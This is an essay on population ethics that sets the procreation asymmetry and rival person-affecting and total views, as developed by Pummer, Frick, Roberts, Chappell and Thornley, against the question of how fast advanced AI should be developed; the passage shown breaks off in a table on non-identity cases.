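# Miserable Future Lives, the Procreation Asymmetry and the Pace of AI Development

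## The question and the views it concerns

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will exist, who they will be, and how well their lives will go. One of its best-known puzzles is the procreation asymmetry, the idea that it is wrong to create a person who would be miserable, but that nobody has a duty to create a person who would be happy. Philosophers usually discuss it using small cases about having children. It also bears on how fast companies and governments should develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because that decision may affect whether humanity survives and, if it does, how an enormous number of later people will live.

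A common argument for slowing AI concerns future people. If AI wipes out humanity, the loss includes every happy life that would have followed, so even a small reduction in that risk seems worth years of delay. Someone who sees no duty to create happy people doesn't count the absence of those lives as a reason to wait. Her view seems to favour speed, because during a delay some people alive now will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. But AI could also lead to a future with a great many miserable lives, and she thinks it wrong to create miserable people. The question is whether this gives her a reason to slow AI after all.

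### Happy lives, miserable lives and the Asymmetry

A person's welfare is how well life goes for that person. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) uses "happiness" for whatever helps make a life worth living, such as pleasure, achievement, friendship or the satisfaction of desires, and "suffering" for whatever helps make a life worth not living. A life is happy if its happiness outweighs its suffering and miserable if its suffering outweighs its happiness, so a miserable life may still contain some good days.

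The definition of a life not worth living looks only at the balance within the life, so it doesn't require a comparison with non-existence. People sometimes describe such a life as one where it would have been better for the person never to have existed, which invites the objection that non-existence can't be better or worse for anybody. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* reports that the philosopher Jeff McMahan analyzes this description as a metaphor, though an intelligible one.

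Existing people are those alive at the time of the decision about AI. Contingent people are those who would exist under some of the available options but not others. Pummer gives the example of a policy to cut carbon emissions. The policy would change when and how people conceive their children, and those changes would compound until, two centuries later, nobody alive would also have existed under business as usual. A decision to speed up or slow down AI would presumably have the same effect. Nearly everyone in the far future is therefore contingent relative to that decision, even if it's certain that there will be people either way.

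Two of Pummer's cases illustrate the Asymmetry. In Happy Eve, you can press a button that creates Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Pressing it would make no one who exists either way better or worse off. Miserable Zeke is the same except that Zeke would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Pummer holds that you may choose not to press Eve's button, and that it is clearly wrong to press Zeke's. His test is whether any particular person would have a complaint against your choice. Zeke would have a very serious complaint if you created him, but if you don't create Eve, she never exists to have one.

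In its general form, the Procreation Asymmetry is the view that there is a moral requirement not to create miserable people because they would be miserable, but no requirement to create happy people because they would be happy. The "because" clauses limit the view to reasons that come from the new person's own welfare. A shrinking country might have reasons to want more children for the sake of the people already living there, and the Asymmetry doesn't deny those reasons. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, states the view more briefly, as a duty to avoid additional bad lives without any requirement to create additional good ones. Many people find both halves obvious, but it is much harder to explain why misery should count against creating someone when happiness doesn't count in favour.

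### How the main views differ

The obvious rival is total utilitarianism, or the total view, which requires us always to bring about the greatest sum of welfare. On this view, Eve's 60 happy years are as good a reason for acting as 60 happy years for someone already alive. Arrhenius notes in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* that the total view seems to imply a duty to have as many children as possible.

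The total view becomes very demanding when there could be large numbers of future people. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500. Giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child, who lives another 70 good years. Giving it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative raises the probability that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival means a future of 10¹⁷ good lives of about 70 years each, that increase is worth ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation. The total view therefore favours the second donation by a factor of ten.

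The most natural way to resist is to take a person-affecting view, on which the reasons for and against an act depend on how it affects particular people. Thornley, who rejects such views, defines them more precisely as views on which the moral importance of a person's welfare depends on when that person exists, whether they actually exist, or whether their existence depends on the choice. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the appeal of these views in a 1973 slogan that Thornley quotes: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

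The slogan leaves open how to evaluate creating unhappy people, and person-affecting views differ on this. The table compares five kinds of person-affecting view with the total view, other things being equal.

| View | An extra happy life | An extra miserable life | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism: only existing people count | No weight | No weight | Bad for the people it kills; no further loss |
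| Necessitarianism: only people who exist on every option count | No weight | No weight | Bad for the people it kills; no further loss |
| Actualism: whoever turns out to be actual counts | Counts in favour if the person comes to exist; no loss otherwise | Counts against if the person comes to exist; no weight otherwise | If it happens, bad only for the people it kills; if it doesn't, the welfare of later people counts too |
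| Asymmetric person-affecting view | No duty to create it | A duty not to create it | Bad for the people it kills; the missing happy lives are no loss, but the absence of miserable ones counts |
| Wide person-affecting view | No duty to add it, but a duty to create the happier of two possible people | Counts only if the view is also asymmetric | Bad for the people it kills; missing miserable lives count only if the view is also asymmetric |
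| Total view | Counts in favour | Counts against | Loses all future welfare, which is very bad if the future would be happy on balance |

Presentists and necessitarians, as the table describes them, ignore miserable contingent people. Zeke doesn't exist yet, and whether he ever does depends on the button, so for them his 60 years of suffering are no reason not to press it. Applied to AI, these views imply that a future with trillions of miserable people would be no reason for delay, so long as none of them is alive today.

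In a case from Thornley, Nikita imposes a small cost on people who exist anyway, which prevents the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If the welfare of extra people doesn't matter at all, and no other kind of reason applies, Nikita acts wrongly, because only the small cost counts. Most readers will think she did the right thing. Slowing AI to avoid a miserable future could have exactly this structure, with delay as the cost. A person-affecting view can recommend Nikita's choice only if it gives weight to the misery of extra people, which in practice means adding the Asymmetry. Without the Asymmetry, the question of whether misery among future people is a reason to slow AI doesn't arise. It does arise on the total view, but it isn't a puzzle there, since future misery and future happiness both count from the start.

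Views with the Asymmetry aren't a fringe position among person-affecting views, either. Most of the worked-out theories that Thornley classifies are asymmetric.

Actualism is an awkward case. Spencer's *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* examines strong actualism, on which an act is right or wrong according to how it compares with its alternatives for whoever actually exists. If you create Eve, she is actual and creating her was better for her, so you had a duty to do it. If you don't, nobody actual is any worse off, and you did nothing wrong. So nobody can violate the duty to create Eve, which fits the happy half of the Asymmetry well enough. If you create Zeke, you act wrongly. But if you don't, no actual person would have been worse off in any way that counts had you created him, so creating him would have been permissible. Spencer thinks this is plainly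 mistaken, because a person who declines to create Zeke is doing what morality requires, not just picking one of two acceptable options.

The defect gets worse when preventing misery burdens existing people. Suppose that slowing AI would prevent a miserable future but leave existing people slightly worse off. If a government slows AI, the miserable people never exist, so the only actual people are those left worse off, and slowing was wrong. If it presses ahead, the miserable people are actual, and pressing ahead was wrong, so the government acts wrongly whatever it does. Spencer's repair, which he calls stable actualism, rests on the principle that an act that would be wrong if done is wrong whether or not anyone does it. This yields both halves of the Asymmetry, so his view is an asymmetric one.

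"Wide" marks a separate distinction, about choices between different possible people, so a view can be both wide and asymmetric. In one of Thornley's examples, you can create either Healthy, with a welfare of 100, or Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. Narrow views let you create either, since neither is harmed by not existing. Wide views treat the two as counterparts, almost as if they were one person who could turn out better or worse off, so you must create Healthy. (Thornley warns that his labels match the older usage only imperfectly.) The distinction matters for the pace of AI development if a slower path would lead to about as many future people with better lives. It doesn't affect whether there should be future people at all, because when one option is extinction, the later generations have no counterparts.

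### What neutrality about extinction leaves open

Asymmetric person-affecting views usually come with neutrality about extinction, the claim that the absence of happy future people is not in itself a reason against extinction. Pummer says he doesn't deny that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, only that the happiness of possible future people is a source of it. An extinction event that killed eight billion people would be a catastrophe for them, and a person-affecting view can condemn it as strongly as any other view would condemn that many deaths.

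To separate neutrality from the harm of early deaths, Thornley compares two futures. In the Good Future, Earth supports ten billion people per century for a billion years, which adds up to 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. In the Short Future, humanity dies out a century from now, soon after the present generation has died of old age. Hardly anyone alive today loses anything in the Short Future, but on the total view it is so much worse that all existing people would have to make their own lives barely worth living to shift less than a one-in-a-million chance from the Short Future to the Good Future. Person-affecting views generally imply no such duty, even if the sacrifice were certain to work.

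Neutrality also leaves open whether the Good Future is the better outcome, because Pummer's view is about which acts are right and wrong, not about the value of outcomes. Someone could agree with him and still hope very much that the Good Future comes about.

An asymmetric view is neutral only about the happiness that would be missing if future people never existed. If the longer future would contain miserable people, their misery counts fully against it, which raises the worry that extinction might be the best outcome. Whether a believer in the Asymmetry can be indifferent between extinction and survival therefore depends on what survival would be like.

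### What the pace of AI affects

A decision about the pace of AI therefore affects at least three things, and the views in the table differ on which of them matter.

- **The lifespan and welfare of existing people.** Advanced AI might cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them, or it might kill them itself. All the views count this. It is also the whole of the subject for Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, who takes "person-affecting" to mean concern for the interests of existing people.
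- **The misery of future people.** The total view and asymmetric views count this in advance. Presentism and necessitarianism leave it out, except for any future people who would exist whatever happens.
- **The happiness of future people.** The total view counts it as a reason to bring those people into existence. An asymmetric view doesn't, though their happiness might still matter in a weaker way, if it can help to justify a risk of misery. A wide view also gives weight to how happy future people are, given that there will be some.

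Most arguments about slowing AI are based either on the interests of existing people alone or on a comparison of those interests with the happiness of future people. Under the asymmetric person-affecting view, the relevant comparison is instead between the interests of existing people and the misery of future people.

The misery of future people might not be small compared with the interests of existing people. In Thornley's Good Future, every life is wonderful. Suppose instead that one life in a million were miserable. That would make 100 billion miserable lives, more than twelve for each person alive today, in a future that almost anybody would call a triumph. This doesn't show that slowing AI is right, since a slower path might lead to just as many miserable lives, but it does mean that someone who accepts the Asymmetry can't treat that misery as negligible.

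Some misery counts even without the Asymmetry. AI could leave an existing person in a condition worse than death, for example as the captive of a regime that keeps its enemies alive to hurt them. Every person-affecting view, including presentism, counts this suffering because the person already exists. If advanced AI can extend lives by centuries, it could also extend this suffering by centuries. Bostrom's calculations leave out this possibility because they give life a positive value throughout and treat AI catastrophe as death. So even a strict presentist may have some reason to slow AI if there is a real chance that such misery would fall on people alive today and that waiting would reduce that chance.

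## Why misery counts against creating someone when happiness does not count in favour

Jan Narveson first discussed the Asymmetry in his 1967 article "Utilitarianism and New Generations", and Jeff McMahan named it in 1981, as Frick recounts in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014). Narveson's slogan about making people happy dates from 1973. Derek Parfit proposed an explanation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined couples who could have either a Wretched Child, whose life would be worse than nothing, or a Happy Child. He proposed that an act is wrong, other things being equal, if it is bad for somebody who ever lives or makes such a person worse off. Having the Wretched Child is bad for him, but not having the Happy Child is bad for nobody, because that child never lives.

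Parfit thought this was the best explanation available but rejected it because of what he called the non-identity problem, which arises in choices like Thornley's between Healthy and Unhealthy. Almost everyone thinks there is a strong reason to create Healthy. But a principle that gives no weight to the happiness the Happy Child would miss also gives no weight to the happiness Healthy would miss. Most later work on the Asymmetry is an attempt to avoid this difficulty, and in 2009 McMahan still described the prospects for a compelling defence as "not promising".

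It's easy to state a rule that gives the right verdicts about the Wretched Child and the Happy Child. Frick quotes one from Ben Bradley, who discusses it without endorsing it. The rule adds up the happiness of the people who will exist whatever you do, then subtracts everybody's suffering. But it gives no reason to prefer Healthy to Unhealthy, and it doesn't explain why anyone should do the sum that way.

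Frick thinks a real explanation of the asymmetry has to answer two objections. The first is that we have reason to save people's lives because more life is good for them, so we should have a similar reason to give people lives. Denying that existence can be better for someone than non-existence doesn't answer this objection because, as McMahan has pointed out, a life can be good for the person who lives it without being better for them than non-existence. The second is that if misery is a reason against creating someone, happiness ought to be a reason in favour.

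The common belief that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them doesn't explain the asymmetry either. Our reasons against creating a miserable person seem about as strong as our reasons against making an existing person miserable. But our reasons to create a happy person, if we have any, seem far weaker than our reasons to make an existing person happy. A general difference between harms and benefits wouldn't produce that pattern.

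### Complaints

The simplest explanation is Pummer's complaint test, which condemns creating Zeke and allows you not to create Eve.

Critics reply that this assumes what it should explain, which is why complaints can make acts wrong when the prospect of gratitude can't make them obligatory. Eve can't complain if you don't create her, but she has every reason to be grateful if you do. Pummer anticipates this objection and answers that many people find the complaint-based view of wrongness compelling quite apart from procreation. That answer is fair but limited. In ordinary cases, anyone who would be grateful for your help also has a complaint if you withhold it. A drowning stranger would thank you for rescuing him and can blame you for walking past. Gratitude and complaint are separable only when somebody's existence depends on your choice, and that is the disputed case. So our confidence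 that we should rescue drowning strangers doesn't show whether the complaint or the prospect of gratitude is the reason.

If we count only the complaints of people who end up existing, the results can be bizarre. Frick imagines that you must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Surely you should create J. But if you do, only J has a complaint, so you should have created K. If you create K, only K has a complaint, so you should have created J.

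Spencer's stable actualism avoids a related problem, the implication that you may create Zeke as long as you don't create him. But on this view, whether you have a duty to create Eve still depends on whether you create her.

On theories where right and wrong depend in this way on the agent's own choice, parents who have a happy child were required to have one, though they may have thought they were free not to. *The Parent Trap* argues that no such theory, including Spencer's, delivers the Asymmetry. The complaint account can avoid this problem if it compares the complaints there would be if you took each option. On that version, you should create J, because J's 25 years of agony make a smaller complaint than K's 50.

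Zeke's button has one certain result, whereas nobody knows what results a policy on the pace of AI will have. But if a government speeds up AI development and miserable people come to exist because of it, they can still complain about the policy, because a complaint doesn't depend on anyone having intended to create them. The non-identity problem doesn't remove their complaint either. Pummer observes that if the future people under a high-carbon policy were miserable, they would have a complaint against it, even though they would never have existed under a cleaner one.

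If the gamble pays off, nobody has a complaint. An account that counts only the complaints people actually end up with would therefore approve a reckless policy whenever it happened to turn out well, which does not help anyone deciding beforehand. Thornley describes the extension of person-affecting views to risky choices as an open question. An obvious approach is to weight the complaints in each possible future by the probability of that future. Assessing each possible person's risk of suffering separately would be a mistake. Any given possible person is astronomically unlikely to exist, so the risk to each would look negligible even if billions of miserable lives were almost certain.

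### Losses that count only where the person exists

Melinda Roberts, a philosopher who has written at length on the Asymmetry, has a different explanation, which she calls variabilism. She holds that everyone matters, but only some of their losses do. A person suffers a loss when someone brings about less well-being for her than they could have. Even a person who never exists can suffer a loss in this sense, since someone could have given her a good life. But a loss has moral weight only in a world where the person who bears it exists at some time. The table applies this rule to Eve and Zeke.

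| | If you press the button | If you don't press it |
|---|---|---|
| Eve, 60 years of happiness | No loss | Eve loses 60 happy years, but she never exists, so the loss has no weight |
| Zeke, 60 years of suffering | Zeke suffers a loss and he exists, so it has full weight | No loss |

For Roberts, a gain matters only if it prevents a loss that has weight. Creating Eve is a gain for her, but the loss it prevents has no weight, so there is no duty to create her.

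Frick objects that this describes the Asymmetry without explaining it. One could just as well say that gains count wherever the person who enjoys them exists, and then Eve's happiness would be a reason to create her. Roberts considers that alternative and replies that she wanted to see whether both halves of the Asymmetry fit into a consistent principle, which the alternative would rule out. This is a good answer to the worry that the Asymmetry is incoherent, but it does little to explain why the Asymmetry is true.

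Roberts also appeals to a simpler judgment. Suppose Ann exists and her life is barely worth living. You can either make her much happier or create a new person, Ben, who would be as happy as Ann could become. You should surely help Ann. Variabilism explains why, but Chappell argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2016) that other explanations do as well or better. We may favour Ann because she is badly off. He finds the choice much less clear if we replace her with Annabelle, who is already doing very well. At most, the case supports giving Ben's happiness less weight than Ann's, whereas variabilism gives it none.

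Variabilism also doesn't explain well why it would be wrong to create Unhealthy instead of Healthy. If you create Unhealthy, Healthy never exists, so the loss to Healthy doesn't count. Roberts accepts this and doubts that having the less happy child is wrong. Frick thinks that conclusion is too much to accept.

Variabilism applies quite easily to a risky policy, because Roberts's definition of a loss doesn't mention procreation or intention. If faster AI leads to miserable people who would not otherwise have existed, each of them suffers a loss with full weight. But, as Thornley notes, Roberts tells us which losses matter but not how they bear on what we ought to do. If we weight losses by their probability, as is usual, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a billion miserable lives counts as much as ten million certain ones. The happiness of new people in the other 99 cases doesn't reduce that figure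 unless we add a further principle that lets happiness make up for suffering.

### Reasons that depend on there being someone

Frick thinks earlier defenders of the asymmetry should have asked how well-being matters, rather than whose well-being matters. Utilitarians treat well-being as something to promote, so that the world contains as much of it as possible. They therefore see no deep difference between improving the lives of existing people and adding new people with good lives. But we don't treat other values this way. Justice is important, for example, but nobody thinks we should create extra people so that they can treat one another justly.

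His favourite comparison is with promises. You have a reason not to make a promise that you won't be able to keep. You have no reason to go around making promises just because you could keep them. The reason to keep a promise depends on there being someone to whom you made it, and Frick thinks our reasons to benefit people depend in the same way on those people existing. His argument for the happy half of the Asymmetry runs as follows:

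1. It matters that people have well-being only because people themselves matter.
2. A person matters because she has moral status, which rests on properties of hers, such as her capacity to have reasons and choose ends.
3. In a world where a person never exists, she has no properties.
4. So in a world without Eve, the absence of her happiness is not a matter of moral concern.

Failing to create Eve is not a matter of concern. It would be if there were a moral reason to create her for the sake of her happiness, so there is no such reason.

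To explain why misery counts against creating someone, Frick proposes that you have a moral reason to make it true that if you create a new person, her life is at least worth living. You can satisfy this reason by creating someone with a decent life or by creating nobody. If the reason arose only after you had created somebody, it would come too late to count against creating Zeke. Frick then adds a rule of inference: if a person you create would unavoidably have a life not worth living, you have a reason not to create her. So you shouldn't create Zeke, but nothing follows about whether to create Eve.

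This account has a big advantage over variabilism, because it can also deal with Healthy and Unhealthy. Frick holds that if you are going to create one of two people, you have a reason to choose the one whose life would go better. That isn't a reason to create anybody, so a woman who prefers to have no children can ignore it.

Frick published the argument again in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), and Chappell replied to that version in *Against Conditional Beneficence*. Chappell points out that Frick allows Zeke's misery to be a reason against creating him even if you never do. The reason comes from the world where Zeke would exist, but you can act on it in a world where he doesn't. Eve's happiness in the world where she would exist could equally be a reason to create her. Frick's argument shows that nobody need lament Eve's absence, but his conclusion follows only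 if there are no reasons other than reasons to lament.

This objection is hard to answer. Frick admits that his rule about ensuring decent lives is itself lopsided, and says he needs the four-step argument to avoid begging the question. If that argument works only by leaving out reasons in favour, he has assumed the Asymmetry after all.

Chappell also dislikes the comparison with promises. Breaking a promise is bad and keeping one is neutral, so if people are like promises, a human life can make things worse but never better. He calls this view of humanity "appallingly nihilistic". The phrase is a bit unfair, since Frick thinks we have reason to want everyone who exists to flourish as much as possible. But Frick recognizes no reason to want people to exist just because they would flourish.

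Aaron (2022) also criticizes this argument, claiming that promising and the other proposed analogues don't really match the Asymmetry. Bykvist and Campbell, in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025), consider Frick's account more plausible than its predecessors but criticize the principle and the rules of inference behind it. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, develops the related idea that some goods are good only under certain conditions. He applies it first to the badness of early death and then to creation, though he claims only to explain how the Asymmetry could be true.

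Risky policies are a bigger problem for Frick's account than for Pummer's or Roberts's. His rule against creating someone applies when her misery is unavoidable, as with certain severe congenital diseases. A government that speeds up AI doesn't make any particular person's misery unavoidable, so the rule, read literally, doesn't apply. Frick's account needs an addition to cover AI, and the comparison with promises suggests one. You may promise a friend a lift in a car that breaks down once a year, but you shouldn't promise to deliver a patient's insulin in a car that breaks down every other day, even though you may well manage it. How wrong it is to make a rash promise depends on how likely you are to fail and how much harm failure would do. By the same reasoning, a policy that risks creating people whose lives aren't worth living is objectionable in proportion to the risk and the misery.

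### Is the Asymmetry only about the burdens of parenthood?

Chappell raises a challenge that doesn't depend on the details of any of these accounts. He thinks the Asymmetry looks like common sense only because we confuse it with a more modest belief, that nobody has to have children. He accepts that belief, but argues that it doesn't follow that there is nothing good about a new person having a wonderful life. In the same way, we don't have to give away everything we own to help the global poor, but nobody concludes from this that their welfare doesn't matter.

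A duty to have children would be extremely demanding. Pregnancy alone, he suggests, is arguably a heavier burden than donating a kidney. A duty not to have a miserable child is no burden to most people, because they wouldn't want to have one anyway. So the two duties differ in practice even if happiness and misery both matter.

To test this, Chappell describes a case without the burden. You learn that a colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant, inaccessible realm unless you pick and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have a good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong. Thornley reports a similar case in which there will be no future generations unless you accept the small pain of scratching your finger. Many person-affecting views permit you to avoid the scratch, and some require you to.

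A defender of the Asymmetry can keep the view despite this case. Pummer says that even if beaming happy people onto a distant planet would make the world better, you'd be under no moral pressure to do it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* disputes the premise that it is good in itself for such lives to come about. Another option is to accept that the happy colony is a reason to leave the apple alone, but deny that it creates a duty to do so. To critics who worry about morality demanding too much, this last reply seems the easiest to accept, since it explains why eating the apple looks so petty.

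*Unraveling the Asymmetry in Procreative Ethics* (2016) distinguishes an abstract Asymmetry from a real-world one that applies only to ordinary human reproduction. The distinction matters for AI policy because the real-world version rests on the burdens of pregnancy and parenthood, which a government doesn't impose on anyone by slowing AI development. Neutrality about extinction therefore needs the abstract version, which Chappell attacks. Delay does impose other burdens, such as the deaths of people whom AI might have cured, but these should be weighed against the happiness of future people and don't justify ignoring it.

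In place of the Asymmetry, Chappell suggests a modest partiality towards people who exist independently of our choice, and he restates this view in *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021). But suppose you can either spare Ann a small harm or prevent the creation of Moe, who would be miserable. If you discount Moe's interests because he need never exist, you might spare Ann the harm. Moe would then exist, his suffering would count in full, and you would predictably regret your choice. A government that put existing people first when setting the pace of AI could make the same mistake on a vast scale. Chappell suggests two ways to avoid this. We can give extra weight to whoever is worst off, who will usually be Moe, or we can refuse to discount anyone's interest in not having a miserable existence.

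### Thornley's dilemma about splitting people

Thornley's main argument against person-affecting views uses a thought experiment that Parfit made famous. Surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue in each of them. If Anna is not split, her life has a welfare of 80. If she is, she has a welfare of 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty then have 100 each.

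A person-affecting view has to classify Lefty and Righty. Suppose it counts them as extra people, whose happiness gives us no reason to create them. Then the stricter views forbid the operation, because Anna gets 70 instead of 80. But the operation looks good for Anna. If only Lefty survived, Anna would have everything that matters in survival, plus a wonderful future, and it's hard to see how Righty's survival could spoil that. The stricter views would therefore forbid what is best for the only person who exists either way, even though they are supposed to be based on how things go for particular people.

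Suppose instead that Lefty and Righty are not extra. Then their happiness counts in the ordinary way, and the problems of the total view return. With enough splitting, many lives barely worth living would be better than fewer wonderful lives. And if humans reproduced by splitting, like amoebae, the present generation could have to give up nearly everything good in their lives for a less than one-in-a-million chance of a long future.

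Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight doesn't help. Thornley describes an operation that leaves Anna with 10 and gives Lefty and Righty 60 each. At half weight that comes to 70, less than the 80 Anna would have without it. Yet the operation seems better for her, because of how it compares with another that gives Anna 10, Lefty 90 and Righty 10. In that case Anna and Lefty alone would have 100 between them, more than 80, and adding Righty's good life doesn't make Anna worse off. Moving to 60 each for Lefty and Righty then raises the total and shares it more equally.

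A defender could accept that Lefty and Righty aren't extra and say that the sacrifices are less troubling here, since people would be making them for their own futures. Thornley isn't persuaded, because he objects to enormous sacrifices for a tiny chance of success, whoever would benefit. He may be right that person-affecting views lose some of their advantage over the total view. But his argument concerns happy lives. If Lefty and Righty were going to be miserable, an asymmetric view would count their misery whether or not they were extra, so the dilemma gives no reason to doubt that misery counts against creating someone.

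### What a sceptic can keep

The other objections are also compatible with the view that we should avoid creating miserable people. Chappell thinks we have reason both to prevent bad lives and to create good ones, and he grants that the reason to prevent bad lives is stronger. Frick observes that nearly everyone who rejects the Asymmetry accepts the half about misery and disputes only the half about happiness. The exceptions include presentists and strict necessitarians.

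So a reader who finds complaints, variabilism and conditional reasons all unconvincing still has a reason not to create miserable lives or run large risks of doing so. But she gives up the claim that we have no duty to create happy lives. She would have to count the happy people who might exist because of a decision about AI, along with the miserable ones.

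## Whether happiness can make up for suffering

People who set the pace of AI development will be choosing between whole futures, not simply whether to create Zeke. Any large future will contain some miserable lives, if only because of rare diseases, bad luck and cruelty. The Asymmetry's implications for such a future depend on whether the happiness of everyone else in it makes any difference.

Suppose happiness can't make up for any suffering, and one life in a million is miserable. Each miserable life then counts fully against the future. Avoiding that future, or making it less miserable, could easily matter more than anything existing people stand to gain from fast AI development. This view could also make extinction look like the best outcome. Suppose instead that one happy life can cancel one equally miserable life. Happy lives outnumber miserable ones by almost a million to one, so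 they far more than cancel the misery. The Asymmetry would then matter to how fast AI should be developed mainly if misery might be far more common than one life in a million, or if slower development would lead to less misery and just as much happiness.

Offsetting means letting happiness cancel or justify suffering. It can happen within one life, as when a long and happy marriage makes up for a lonely childhood, or between lives, as when the happiness of many people makes it acceptable to create one miserable person. The total view allows both, but it also implies a duty to create happy people. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry and wants to allow offsetting needs a view on which happy lives can cancel miserable ones but there is never a duty to create happy lives.

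That is consistent with the Asymmetry, though it may not seem so. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* states the view in terms of reasons that can require an act, not reasons that only justify or commend one. So someone can accept both halves of the Asymmetry and still think that the happiness of possible people can help justify an act.

### If happy lives offset nothing

Thomas starts from the Harm Minimization View, which the philosopher Michael McDermott developed and which allows no offsetting between lives. For each person who would exist under an option, you compare their welfare with what they would have had under the alternative that is best for them, counting non-existence as a welfare of zero. Any shortfall is the harm to that person. You then choose the option with the least total harm. Creating Zeke harms him and declining to create Eve harms nobody, so the view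 yields the Asymmetry.

This view handles mixed populations badly. In one of Thomas's cases, you can create either nobody or three people: Eve and Cain, each with a welfare of 10, and Abel, with a welfare of −1. Creating them harms only Abel, by one unit, so the view implies that you must create nobody. Adding a billion more people as happy as Eve wouldn't change this.

The view also goes wrong when there are more than two options, as there always are with the pace of AI. In this example Adam exists whatever you do.

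| | Adam | Eve | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | Doesn't exist | 10 |
| Option 2 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Option 3 | −200 | 100 | 220 |

Option 2 beats option 1 and option 3 when compared with each separately. But when all three are available, the Harm Minimization View favors option 1, because the availability of option 3, which is dreadful, gives Eve a large complaint about option 2.

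Opponents of offsetting can avoid this mistake by counting only the misery of people whose lives are miserable overall. They still have to reject the group of Eve, Cain and Abel, which some will do willingly. Eve's happiness does nothing for Abel, and it would be odd to tell him that it makes his misery acceptable. This objection to offsetting gets stronger with larger numbers. If happiness and suffering simply add up, a hundred thousand lives barely worth living, at +1 each, can offset a thousand lives of torment at −100 each. Arrhenius has called a similar implication of the total view the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

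But rejecting all offsetting has a serious drawback. Anyone who has children will probably have a miserable descendant eventually, so nearly all procreation would be wrong, however happy most of the descendants were.

### Happiness as permission

Pummer looks for a position in between. He distinguishes requiring reasons, which can make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which can only make an act allowable despite the reasons against it. For example, if a boulder is about to crush a stranger and you can stop it only by putting your legs in its path, the stranger's life is a strong requiring reason to help. The loss of your legs is a permitting reason not to, strong enough that you may refuse. You may also save him, because a permitting reason never makes the other choice wrong. If helping would only muddy your shoes, you would have to help.

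In Pummer's theory, the happiness of possible people plays the same part as your legs. The theory has four main claims:

1. (i) Any suffering in a life is a requiring reason not to create it, and more suffering makes a stronger reason.
2. (ii) Happiness in a life is never a requiring reason to create it.
3. (iii) Happiness is a permitting reason to create someone rather than someone else or nobody, but only to the extent that this option brings about more happiness than the other.
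4. (iv) If you could create the same person with more happiness or less, you have a requiring reason to choose more.

Under a further rule, the Reasons-Wrongness Link, an act is wrong if and only if the requiring reasons, on balance, favour some alternative and the permitting reasons for the act over that alternative are too weak. One such alternative is enough to make the act wrong. Suppose that by giving up your legs you could save either Albert alone or both Albert and Betty. You may keep your legs and save neither, but you may not save Albert alone, since saving both would require no greater sacrifice. By the same rule, a government can't defend a fast path to advanced AI just by showing that it compares well with extinction. The fast path must also be permissible when compared with every slower one.

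Pummer's Happy Amy case shows how the claims work together. You can create Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering. Her life would be well worth living, but she'd still have those 6 months to hold against you. This is a requiring reason not to create her (claim i), and her happiness is not a requiring reason to create her (claim ii). With only these two claims, it would be wrong to have any child who would ever suffer. Claim (iii) avoids this result, because under it Amy's 60 happy years make creating her permissible, though not required.

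In Happy & Miserable, the same 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering are split between two people. Albert would have only the happiness, and Zara would have only the suffering. You must create both or neither. Many people who would willingly create Amy think it wrong to create this pair. Pummer agrees that happiness seems to justify less suffering when it belongs to somebody else, but he thinks it can still justify some. He thinks you may press a button that would create billions of very happy people on a distant planet along with one slightly miserable person. He suspects that this is permissible even if the miserable person is Zeke, with his 60 years of suffering. But he doesn't think that any number of barely happy people could justify creating Zeke.

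This fits most people's reactions better than simple addition does, but it doesn't specify how many happy lives it takes to make up for a miserable one. The ratio of happy to miserable lives is one to one for Albert and Zara and billions to one for the distant planet, and the theory gives a clear answer in both cases. It gives no clear answer about a future where one life in a million is miserable, or a much worse one where one in a hundred is. The futures that AI might bring about could fall in this range.

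### Comparing futures with different inhabitants

Because the pace of AI development affects who is born, a fast path and a slow path would eventually lead to entirely different people. This creates the non-identity problem for anyone who bases right and wrong on whether the people affected have a complaint. If the fast path leads to lives that are worth living but much worse than those on the slow path, the people living them can't complain that the slow path would have been better for them, because they would never have existed on it.

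Pummer's solution counts the suffering inside worthwhile lives. In Basic Non-Identity, you can create nobody, create Amy with 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering, or create Bobby with 60 years of happiness and no suffering. The only requiring reason is the reason against creating Amy, which comes from her suffering. Her happiness permits you to create her anyway if the alternative is nobody, but not if the alternative is Bobby, because he would be just as happy and claim (iii) counts only extra happiness. So creating Amy is wrong, although it would have been permissible if Bobby hadn't been an option.

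Changing the amounts of happiness and suffering changes the verdict:

| Amy's life | Bobby's life | May you create Amy? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 happy years, 6 months of suffering | 60 happy years, no suffering | No |
| 60 happy years, 6 months of suffering | 60 happy years, 1 month of suffering | No |
| 60 happy years, 6 months of suffering | 40 happy years, 1 month of suffering | Perhaps, if 20 extra happy years are enough |
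| 40 happy years, no suffering | 60 happy years, no suffering | Yes |
| 40 happy years, 6 months of suffering | 60 happy years, 6 months of suffering | No, if the Silencing Principle is true |

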